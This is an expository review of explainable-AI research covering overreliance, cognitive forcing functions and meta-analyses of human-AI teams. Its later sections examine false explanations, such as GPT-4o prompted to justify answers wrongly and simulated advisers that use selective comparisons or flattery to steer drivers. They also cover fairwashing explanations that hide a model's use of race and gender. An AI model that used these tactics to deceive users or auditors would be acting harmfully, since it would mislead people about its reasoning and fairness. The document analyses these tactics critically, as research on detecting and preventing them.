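| Did the explanation allow verification? | No complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without explanations | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 5 |

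The perfect separation is a reason for some caution. The two researchers decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. The maze experiments count as one of the five successes, but in a small maze the coloured line made no difference to overreliance, even though it was just as easy to verify. An explanation evidently also has to save effort compared with solving the problem unaided.

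Fok and Weld's argument can be tested on cases that nobody has tried. Suppose the question is which of three exits has the shortest path from the start. A line to the recommended exit shows that the exit can be reached, but not that the other two are further away. If Fok and Weld are right, this line would not help, but lines showing the shortest path to each exit would. Such an experiment would be more convincing than another reclassification of old results.

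The apartment formula had the same limitation. Participants could use it to check the model's arithmetic but not to judge whether a third bathroom was worth $350,000, and only the bathroom's value was relevant to the price.

Explanations that describe the system's process can still reveal an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer classifier that relies on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think that revealing such faults rarely improves decisions. Often the system is wrong for a reason that looks sensible, as with the praise for the special effects. Other times it is right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject the correct answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from scratch. People also need enough knowledge to recognise a fault.

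Being able to verify an answer doesn't supply a better one. If a person can always tell whether the system is right, and solves the remaining cases as well as she solves the rest, the accuracy of the pair is

$$A_{\text{team}} = a + (1-a)\,h$$

where *a* is the system's accuracy and *h* is her own. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that is right only 10% of the time. It raises one person from 80% to 82% and another from 50% to 55%, even though neither ever accepts a wrong answer. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the same two people would reach 96% and 90%. Perfect verification is therefore most valuable when the system is already good, provided that its mistakes are ones that people can correct.

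Some predictions cannot be checked when the decision is made. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications for which a system makes the same recommendation. One borrower later repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the recommendation both times relied on the system appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she could not have told the two cases apart. In tasks like this, researchers count some errors as overreliance that no explanation could have revealed. Fok and Weld propose instead to call reliance appropriate when the system is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know at the time.

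On this view, faithfulness matters less than many researchers have assumed, at least for a single decision. A system might have produced "Ulm" from patterns in its training data and looked up the encyclopaedia sentence afterwards. The sentence would be an unfaithful account of how the system got the answer, but it would still settle the question. Faithful explanations remain useful to developers who want to find faults in a model or predict how it will behave on new data. Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about the judge and the risk score also still applies, because the judge has no comparable source to check the score against.

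*Knowing About Knowing* found that explanations did not help people rely on a system more appropriately when answering logic questions. The 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about a short passage, and some saw explanations that marked the logical units the system had used. Logic questions seem to be a promising case because a reader can in principle check whether an argument holds, but verifying the system's answer meant working through the logic of the passage, which was most of the task.

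The same study tested a tutorial that showed people the correct answers and why their own choices were wrong. Participants who had overestimated their performance judged it more accurately afterwards. They also relied on the system more appropriately, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Those who had underestimated themselves relied on the system significantly less appropriately than before, perhaps because they learned that they were better than they had thought and concluded that they were better than the system.

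### Making people think first

The remaining account is that people decide whether to follow a system from a general view of its competence, rather than by examining each explanation. On this account, they form that view partly from the fact that the system gives reasons. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos base *To Trust or to Think* on this idea, which they take from dual-process theory. According to that theory, people make most decisions quickly by rules of thumb, and reason slowly and deliberately only when something prompts them to. Medicine uses techniques called cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis, to prompt deliberate reasoning.

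Three versions of the meal experiment used such functions: one made people ask for the suggestion, one made them answer first, and one made them wait 30 seconds. Two other versions showed everything immediately, and one of these added a confidence score when the system was unsure.

Participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. The explanation listed the ingredients that the simulated system had recognised and compared four possible replacements. Wrong suggestions occurred because the system had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Participants could notice this error because the ingredient was in the picture but not on the list.

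Few people who saw the suggestion immediately used the clue. These are the shares of correct answers on questions where the system was wrong.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient removed and best replacement chosen | 18% | 3% | 9% |

A wrong suggestion lowered the first figure by 41 points when people saw it immediately, and the forcing functions recovered 19 of those points. The forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another. People given one still did much worse than people who had no help. The forcing functions also seem to have reduced accuracy somewhat when the system was right.

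These results fit the idea that people normally skim explanations, but they don't show that the forcing functions made anyone read more closely. People who have waited 30 seconds or committed to an answer have had time to form their own opinion, and may reject a wrong suggestion because they disagree with it, without looking at the list of ingredients. Every version with AI help included explanations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of thinking about the explanation from that of thinking about the meal. In the apartment experiments, making estimates first also removed the harm caused by the formula, and there too people may have benefited mainly from looking at the apartment itself.

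Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. Participants found the forcing functions significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but wanted to use them almost as much (3.62 against 3.78), and neither this difference nor the one in trust was significant. Participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Comfortable designs may make people careless, but the same pattern would appear if some people trust the system more than others whatever the design.

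The benefits depended partly on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the suggestion was wrong, the forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Low scorers may therefore have detected the error about as often but struggled to find the best replacement.

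If people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, adding one can increase overreliance, which the effort account cannot explain. But written directions through a maze did not increase it, and neither did the placebo explanation that clinicians saw when choosing antidepressants. One possible reason is that neither contained an argument for the answer. A list of turns does not make an exit seem more plausible, whereas highlighted words of praise make a review look positive, and a short argument makes an LSAT answer look correct. If so, people are persuaded by what an explanation contains, as Koehler's work on confidence suggests, and making them read more carefully will help only if careful reading can reveal the mistake. Bansal and colleagues' two-sided and adaptive explanations gave readers a case for a second answer but brought no improvement over a confidence score.

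### What the averages conceal

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that experiments with different scales can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference to either figure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to which tasks people and AI share, and how they share them.

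Relative ability mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the collection tested different tasks with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

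The null result for explanations is weaker evidence than the number of experiments suggests. To be included, an experiment had to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together, but it did not have to test the same advice with and without an explanation. The analysis therefore partly compares experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and systems. Results varied greatly for reasons other than chance. The researchers suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on features such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. An average effect of zero is consistent with coloured lines helping in large mazes and doing nothing in small ones, while other explanations do harm elsewhere.

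The meta-analysis also used overall performance as its outcome, so gains when the advice is right can cancel losses when it is wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Combining such averages cannot reveal a rise in overreliance, however many studies are included.

Experiments that add an explanation to otherwise identical advice measure the explanation's effect more directly. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who did a task with two possible answers with no help, with predictions, or with both predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit.

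A newer synthesis seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, a category that excludes simple classifiers and systems simulated by researchers. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). People with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed that comparison.

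The finding about explanations was exploratory, and the researchers warn that it may reflect other features of the studies in which the AI gave explanations. It also concerns gains over people working alone, which people can achieve by blindly accepting advice from an AI that is stronger than they are. In these data, the gains were larger when the AI was stronger. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the results. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors in how the agents recorded whether an explanation was present could have affected the result.

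## What does a false explanation do to the person who reads it?

The meta-analyses compare experiments by whether the AI gave an explanation, not whether it was true. A false explanation can do harm even when the recommendation is right, because it may lead the reader to reject good advice or believe something untrue. It can be false about the subject, such as a claim that flowing curves are typical of Georgian houses, or about the system, such as a claim that a classifier used a patient's age when it chose at random. A reader who knows the subject can catch the first kind of false claim, but that knowledge doesn't reveal the second.

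### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 Americans to sort photographs of buildings into three styles. Everyone first read a description of each style. Art Nouveau buildings have flowing, asymmetrical curves, Art Deco buildings have angular vertical lines, and Georgian buildings are symmetrical and mostly made of brick, stone or wood. Participants then classified six buildings unaided, 12 with whatever help their group received, and six more unaided. Finally, they described each style in their own words.

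Participants classified 12 buildings by style in four groups of 40. One group had no help, and the other three saw an AI's answer, either alone, with a correct explanation, or with a false one. The language model GPT-4o supplied the answers and explanations, and the researchers made sure that every answer was right. The prompt for the false explanations, printed in a 2024 preprint of the study, told the model to classify the building and then justify its answer incorrectly, using real elements of the image. The false explanations therefore mentioned things that participants could see, but gave features of other styles as the reasons. Participants could reopen the style descriptions at any time, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch.

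| Group | First test, unaided | With help | Second test, unaided | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and false explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The first column follows from the second test and the improvement that Spitzer and colleagues report for each group.

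Measuring only reliance would miss any harm to what these people learned, because the AI was always right and accepting a right answer counts as good reliance. Someone could correctly label a house Georgian because the AI did, but wrongly learn from its explanation that angular vertical lines are a mark of Georgian architecture. She might then misjudge the next house she saw without help. People who read false explanations accepted the AI's answers almost as often as people who read none (86.0% against 87.9%), and the difference was not significant.

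Spitzer and colleagues conclude that false explanations taught people flawed ways of reasoning, which hindered them when they later worked without the AI. They call this a misinformation effect, a term from memory research for how false information can distort what people remember about an event.

The data only weakly support the conclusion that reading false explanations impairs people's unaided performance. On the second unaided test, people who had read false explanations did not do significantly worse than those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.356) or those who had read correct explanations (p = 0.085). The preprint presented the second comparison as support for the hypothesis. The journal version does not, but its abstract still reports impaired ability.

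Most of the nine-point gap between the group that read correct explanations and the group that read false ones existed before anyone saw the AI. The correct-explanation group was almost seven points ahead on the first test. It then improved by 13.7 points, while the false-explanation group improved by 11.2. On a six-building test, that 2.5-point difference is about one extra correct answer for every seven people.

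Spitzer and colleagues also point out that when the AI's help ended, accuracy fell furthest in the group that had seen false explanations, but the drop was only slightly larger than among people who had seen the AI's answers without explanations (22.7 points compared with 22.5). Much of the drop in both groups must come from losing advice that was always correct.

The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read false explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers (one-sided p = 0.046), though a two-sided test would give about 0.09. Their descriptions were not significantly worse than those of the other two groups. Correct explanations did not improve the descriptions compared with the AI's answers alone.

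These results do not show that false explanations are harmless to learners. Each person classified only six buildings in the second test, and the published statistics are compatible with anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about nine, relative to seeing the answers alone. The study took 15 minutes on average, so it cannot show how long any false belief would last. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological research in which misinformation kept affecting people's reasoning after it was corrected. They also cite an experiment on medical diagnosis by Vicente and Matute, in which people picked up an AI's pattern of errors and became worse at the task themselves, but that experiment tested wrong advice rather than false explanations of right advice.

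Morrison and colleagues studied reliance on AI in another visual task, identifying birds, and examined explanations that did not fit the AI's prediction. According to Spitzer and colleagues, these explanations led people with no knowledge of birds to rely on the AI inappropriately. Few participants in the building study knew much about their task either, yet false explanations barely changed how often they accepted the AI's answers. The results may differ because Morrison and colleagues included wrong advice as well as right advice, so a false explanation could make wrong advice convincing or make right advice look doubtful.

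### Rejecting right answers

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) focused on how misleading explanations can make people doubt correct advice. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, each with an answer and an explanation from a simulated version of ChatGPT. The explanations were misleading for six of the 13 correct answers and for all six wrong ones. To build trust, the researchers put nine of the correct answers in a row at the start.

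One puzzle asked which word did not belong with the others. The simulated system correctly chose "flowers", but gave the wrong reason, that the other words were colours. They were names of flowers, which often double as names of colours, so the explanation sounded sensible and fitted the answer.

When the advice was right, students were less accurate with misleading explanations than with correct ones (p < 0.001). A randomly chosen score from the puzzles with correct explanations would be higher than one from those with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. The students' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly, which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students did not notice the bad explanations. However, the result is not strong evidence that confidence was the same, because the study had 22 people and the p-value was 0.086.

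Cabitza and colleagues give two accounts of why accuracy fell, and only the first fits the data. They define the "XAI halo effect" as a bad explanation making people wary of good advice, so that they reject it. Later they suggest that students were satisfied with the explanation and stopped checking the answer. But the advice was correct, so satisfied students who followed it would have been right. Students who got these puzzles wrong must have departed from the advice, either because the explanation made them suspicious or because they applied its faulty reasoning and reached a different answer.

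The two kinds of explanation also came with different puzzles, which could have produced the difference in accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues reply that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, so the true effect may be larger. More seriously, no participant saw the answers without explanations, so we can't tell whether misleading explanations lowered accuracy or correct ones raised it, as a valid argument for the right answer easily could.

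The misleading explanations seemed to harm weaker students most, and Cabitza and colleagues compare this with the difference Morrison and colleagues found between experts and non-experts. However, Cabitza and colleagues identified the weaker students by their accuracy in the same experiment, so a student whom the explanations had badly confused was more likely to be classed as weak.

### Predictions that people can hardly check

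In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) chose questions that, unlike a logic puzzle, were nearly impossible for participants to work out themselves. From a short list of measurements, 162 people had to judge whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. The researchers left out cases with extreme values that would have made the answer obvious.

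Each participant judged eight cases from two of these subjects. For each one, they gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the prediction of a supposed machine learning system and chose whether to keep or change their answer. The system predicted at random, and the researchers selected cases so that it was right exactly half the time. One group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw explanations.

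A simple program generated these explanations by searching the dataset for the cases most similar to the one in question. If at least 60% of them matched the prediction, the explanation included that percentage. One such explanation was that the system predicted a low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. If fewer matched, the program listed features on which the case differed from its closest neighbours, with the claim that the system would have given the opposite answer if those features had been different.

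The percentages were accurate, but the explanations misdescribed the system, which had not considered any features. The explanations also left out how many similar cases each percentage was based on, which could have been very few.

People who saw explanations were more likely to switch to the system's answer when they had disagreed with it. Their odds of switching were 2.18 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). Someone who would have switched 30% of the time without an explanation would switch about 48% of the time with one, though the interval runs from 31% to 66%. Participants who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers (p = 0.037), and more inclined to agree that they trusted the system (p = 0.005) and would trust it to label the remaining cases alone (p = 0.034).

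In the study by Sadeghi and colleagues, the explanations made the largest difference among people who were fairly confident in their first answer. These people switched less than 25% of the time without an explanation and more than 50% of the time with one. The researchers had expected the largest effect among people who were unsure. The variation between confidence levels was not significant, so this pattern may be due to chance.

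The rise in trust was unwarranted, since the system was no more accurate than a coin flip. The extra switching is harder to judge, because the published analysis combines switches to right and wrong answers. Some of the explanations were useful despite being unfaithful. If 86% of similar people are at low risk, that is a reason to think this person is too, however the system reached its prediction. In the stroke cases, the system gave such a percentage with every right prediction and the claim about different features with every wrong one. A participant who found the percentages more convincing would have done well on those cases, though relying on them would not have worked for rain or water.

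Sadeghi and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagree about trust partly because some used tasks that people could easily check. When people can see for themselves whether a system is right, an explanation adds little. This would help explain why highlighted words did not raise trust in the classifiers that labelled offensive tweets. But Sadeghi and colleagues did not include an easy task for comparison. Most people could not check the Eurovision predictions in Spillner and colleagues' study either, yet the false explanations had no detectable effect on switching, which does not fit the argument. That study was small enough to have missed an effect as large as the one Sadeghi and colleagues found, so the two do not contradict each other outright.

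### A guide to explaining is also a guide to deceiving

Researchers drawing on psychology and other social sciences have found that people prefer a few selected causes to a complete account, want to know why one thing happened rather than another, take little interest in probabilities, and treat explanation as a form of conversation. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, argue that anyone who knows what people want from explanations also knows how to deceive them. Because people prefer a few selected causes, an explainer can easily leave out the awkward ones. An explainer can also make an option look good by comparing it only with worse ones.

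They imagine a shopkeeper who pays for a navigation system to send drivers past the shop. In their experiment, 50 people looked at maps showing several routes, each marked with its travel time, and chose one. They then saw a recommendation, usually for a longer route, and chose again. Four simulated advisers used different tactics:

- One gave long, truthful but uninformative accounts of matters such as traffic signals and topography.
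- One compared its route only with slower ones.
- One presented general formulas relating time, distance and speed.
- One flattered the participant's taste.

The long-winded adviser and the one with selective comparisons each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. The adviser that used formulas did so 15% of the time, and the one that used flattery 18%. Masters and colleagues emphasise that 88% of participants changed their minds, but this includes anyone who did so even once during the experiment. 40% of participants chose the long-winded adviser when asked which they would install in their car, 38% chose the one with selective comparisons, and 12% wanted none.

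These results fit only part of the argument. Selective comparison worked, as expected from advice on good explanations. But the long-winded adviser worked equally well, even though its explanations were the opposite of what people are supposed to like, and the conversational one mostly failed. The danger may therefore come less from advice on good explanations than from any text that makes the system seem to have considered more than the reader has. The long explanations resemble placebic ones in this respect.

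Changing route was not always a mistake, either. Participants could see from the travel times which route was fastest, but they knew nothing about traffic or road conditions, and a driver might reasonably accept a few more minutes for an easier journey. The advisers gave no genuine evidence that the journey would be easier, but participants who assumed that the system had more information about the roads were not ignoring their own interests.

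Masters and colleagues propose that designers present only relevant information, let users make their own comparisons, avoid human-like behaviour, and make the full data behind a recommendation available on request. Where possible, they would have the system show information without recommending anything. They tested some of these ideas with another adviser, which still recommended a route for its own benefit but ranked the routes by speed in a plain table. This adviser changed people's choices only 10.7% of the time. It gave no explicit explanation, so the improvement could come from removing the persuasive text, adding the table, or both. The table also showed people directly that the recommended route was slower, which Fok and Weld would count as help with verification.

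### Checking, feedback and control groups

These four studies differ in what they falsified and in what participants could do about it.

| Study | What was false or misleading | Could people check the answer? | Did a group get the same advice without an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Reasons that belonged to other building styles | Partly, using the style descriptions | Yes |
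| Cabitza and colleagues | Reasons that did not apply to the puzzle | Yes, by solving the puzzle | No |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | The account of how the system decided | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Masters and colleagues | Selective, empty or flattering reasons | Travel time only | No |

Only the studies by Spitzer and by Sadeghi can separate the effect of a false explanation from the effect of the advice itself, and their results differ. False explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted right answers about buildings, but they made people more likely to adopt random predictions about strokes, rain and water. The difference could arise because explanations matter most when people cannot check the answer. It could equally arise because the explanations about buildings clashed with the answers they were meant to support, while those about strokes were written to support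 them. Acceptance also had less room to rise in the building study, because people already accepted 88% of the answers without any explanation.

Being able to check the advice did not reliably protect people. The students could have solved the puzzles and the drivers could read the travel times, yet misleading explanations were associated with errors or changes of mind in both experiments. Neither study measured whether anyone checked. The studies also lacked a group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it is unclear how many students would have rejected the right answers, or how many drivers would have taken the recommended route, without one.

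None of the four papers describes giving participants feedback on their answers. Feedback might have shown people in Sadeghi's experiment that the system was guessing, and it might have stopped the students from relying on the explanations. But feedback may not make up for faulty explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how well people learned to predict an AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants received feedback after each of 20 practice predictions. The group given fully correct explanations was reliably better than chance by the seventh prediction. When explanations were 85% correct or less, average accuracy was never distinguishable from guessing during practice. This analysis was exploratory, and it concerns what people learned about the AI, not how well they made their own decisions.

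## Can a biased model be explained so that people approve it?

People deciding whether a court should use a model may have only an explanation of how it works. Lakkaraju and Bastani created this situation with a model that predicted which defendants were too risky to release on bail, based partly on their race and gender. Nearly all the law students who saw the model itself would have refused to deploy it, but most of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender would have approved it.

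### Perfect fidelity without faithfulness

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's output in every case (perfect fidelity) and still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not identify what the model used. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The model uses only the one that people object to, and the explanation uses only the other. Because the values are always equal, the explanation gives the same output as the model.

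Suppose everyone in the northern half of a town is black and everyone in the southern half is white. If a model classes black defendants as risky, the explanation that it classes northerners as risky will match all its predictions. A model that used the district would class the same people as risky, so the explanation is wrong only about the reason. That error still matters to anyone who thinks a court must not decide by race. If black families moved south, the model would still class them as risky, and anyone relying on the explanation would predict its decisions wrongly.

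In symbols, an explanation *E* of a model *B* is misleading when

$$\mathcal{O}(E) \neq \mathcal{O}^*(B)$$

Here $\mathcal{O}(E)$ is 1 if a person who has read the explanation trusts the model and 0 otherwise, and $\mathcal{O}^*(B)$ is 1 if the model deserves trust and 0 otherwise.

To work out when misleading explanations exist, Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that readers approve a model if its explanation includes the features they want, omits the features they object to and matches the model often enough. Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, so a second theorem covers looser correlations. Under this theorem, a misleading explanation exists if the permitted features carry nearly all the information in the prohibited ones and a readable explanation can describe the resulting behaviour well.

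To illustrate how the theorem adds up errors with invented numbers, suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model in 1% of cases. A second model, which avoids race and gender, disagrees with the original in only 2%, because the other features reveal most of what race and gender would. Requiring an explanation of the second model to look acceptable adds another 1%. The theorem counts the 2% twice, so the total is 6%. If readers tolerate explanations that are wrong in 6% of cases, an acceptable-looking explanation of the biased model must exist. One may exist even when the total exceeds what they tolerate, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

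### The bail experiment

The experiment used data on about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each. The researchers recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest at least some familiarity. The students first marked which features a model should use and which it should leave out. They most often excluded race and gender, and most often included previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

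Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that went against both preferences by using race and gender and ignoring the two most wanted features. One of its rules classed black men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was right for 83% of defendants who were not in its training data. It was a short set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and present it as a black box to the rest.

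The researchers also produced three explanations, which differed in whether they named the two prohibited features and the two wanted features. In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, chosen at random. The students then answered yes or no when asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model | Likely count | 95% interval |
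|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% | 1 of 11 | 0.2% to 41% |
| Explanation naming all four features | 98.9% | 10% | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Explanation naming none of the four | 97.3% | 70% | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Explanation naming only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% | 8 of 9 | 52% to 99.7% |

The last two columns were calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper. The final count could also be seven of eight, but eight of nine better fits the paper's claim that the last explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. The counts add up to 39 or 40 people instead of 41.

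The intervals are very wide, so the individual percentages mean little. The ratio of 9.8 is especially fragile, because it would have fallen to about 4.9 if one more student had approved the model itself. But the main contrast is too large to be plausibly due to chance. On these counts, two of the 21 students who saw race and gender named would have deployed the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who did not (p < 0.0001 by an exact test). The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. Adding the wanted features may have made no difference, since chance could easily explain the gap between seven of ten and eight of nine (p = 0.58).

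Fidelity cannot account for the result, because almost no students approved the model after seeing the explanation that matched it best, while 70% approved it after seeing the one that matched it worst. The researchers had also told every student that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most still approved the model when the explanation left out race and gender. Because every student got this warning, it is unclear whether it had any effect.

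Heat maps of biased models mostly did not help the hospital clinicians who saw them. These students, however, reacted readily to bias when they saw the word "race" in a rule. They may have been unusually alert to it because they had earlier told the researchers which features a model should leave out.

The question was also hypothetical, and each student answered it only once. A court choosing a model could ask for its error rates or a trial period. The experiment shows that the selective explanations raised approval above the level among students who could read the model itself. It cannot show whether they raised approval above what an unexplained model would get, because no group judged the model without an explanation. The researchers also relied on the students who could read the model to decide that it did not deserve trust, so the "correct" verdict was the opinion of about 11 students.

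### Fairwashing

An organisation could use such an explanation on purpose to make an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that fears an audit or a lawsuit and hands over a short list of rules that supposedly describes its model. They measured a model's unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often it made a favourable prediction:

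$$\text{unfairness} = \left|P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{group 2})\right|$$

One of Aïvodji and colleagues' models used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and its predictions had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a list of rules that matched the model's predictions in 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points. Another model, which predicted reoffending, had a gap of 17 points between racial groups. A list with a gap of 8 points matched that model in only 74.8% of cases.

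These explanations mislead differently from the ones in the bail experiment. An explanation that matched every output would have the same gap as the model, so one with a smaller gap must be wrong about some people. An auditor who compared the second list with the model's decisions would find that a quarter of them didn't match. Even 90.8% agreement is less impressive if most people get the same prediction. If a bank rejects 85 of every 100 applicants, the claim that it rejects everyone is right 85% of the time and has no gap.

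A single rejected applicant is easier to mislead, because she can compare the explanation only with her own result. Aïvodji and colleagues examined 2,634 women and 285 black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions. For each person, they found a list of rules that matched the model's prediction for that person but was much less unfair than the model among people with similar records.

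A true explanation can also mislead. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group, or if she had earned twice as much. Both statements may be true, but only the first would give her grounds to complain. Such statements, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, are called counterfactual explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 of them for each applicant in a widely used set of German credit data.

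LIME and SHAP are no safeguard either, because both failed to name the protected feature in the models that Slack and colleagues built.

### Noticing bias and correcting it

These demonstrations show that acceptable explanations of biased models exist, but they did not test how people respond to those explanations. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) measured the decisions people made with manipulated explanations, not just whether they approved of a model. In tasks about income and reoffending, people who saw manipulated explanations made false positive errors more unequally across groups than people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations (p < 0.05). In a third task, the same was true of false negatives (p < 0.01). This is evidence that manipulated explanations can do more harm than ordinary ones, but it does not show that ordinary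 explanations are better than none.

An honest explanation may not make decisions fairer either. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised women's colleges. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

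The charts helped people notice the bias when the feature was gender but not when it was university. The university charts correctly showed the feature that the model used, but to see the bias, people had to connect the university with gender themselves. A biased model can therefore look fair even when its explanation is faithful.

The charts also made people agree more with the biased predictions in both versions, including the one where they had noticed the unfairness. This seems to conflict with the bail experiment, where mentioning race and gender led nearly everyone to reject the model. The difference may be that the law students judged the model as a whole and could refuse it, whereas Goyal and colleagues asked for a decision on each loan applicant. People who disliked the model still had to make each decision, and the chart gave them reasons for the model's answer.

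Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model favoured one gender, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. In the university version, participants recognised the unfairness more often if they got both pieces of information, or if they got only the first but also had a chart. These participants then predicted on-time repayment for more women. Some of the improvement may have come from learning that the study was about fairness, which the researchers had not mentioned before. The remedy also requires someone who knows about the bias and is willing to disclose it.

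A developer can influence people's opinion of a model by choosing the style of explanation. In *Explaining Models*, a study of more than 160 crowd workers, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) found that some styles made an algorithm seem less fair, while others raised people's confidence in its fairness. Different styles were also better at exposing different kinds of unfairness, so an honest developer could not rely on a single style either.

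*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness itself. Forty-eight people made parole decisions without help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations accompanied by a statement about bias. The researchers conclude that these statements made decisions fairer. But the bias figures came from a random number generator. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a statement about bias, not whether anyone can produce an accurate one. A dishonest developer could just as easily supply a reassuring figure.

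### Letting people see more of the model

One response is to let people examine a model from several angles. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment an interactive tool that produced different explanations on request, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. One of the six trusted the model, about the same share as among students who had seen the model itself.

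The 95% interval for one in six runs from 0.4% to 64%, again by calculation, so the true share could be more than half. Eight of nine approved the model after seeing the most selective explanation, and the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). However, the paper does not describe random assignment to this group, and the students had already named race and gender as the features that worried them. A user who did not suspect a feature might never ask about it.

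The question about race can also produce a false alarm. An explanation that gives separate rules for each race will mention race whether or not the model uses it. Someone who reads those rules could conclude that the model uses race, as ProPublica did about COMPAS, which Rudin considers a mistake. If the company under investigation supplies the tool, the company also controls the answers.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest explanations that show which features cause the output to change. In the town where race and district always coincide, this would mean giving the model an imaginary black defendant from the south. If the model classifies him as risky, it uses race. Real cases could not reveal this, because they include no black defendants from the south.

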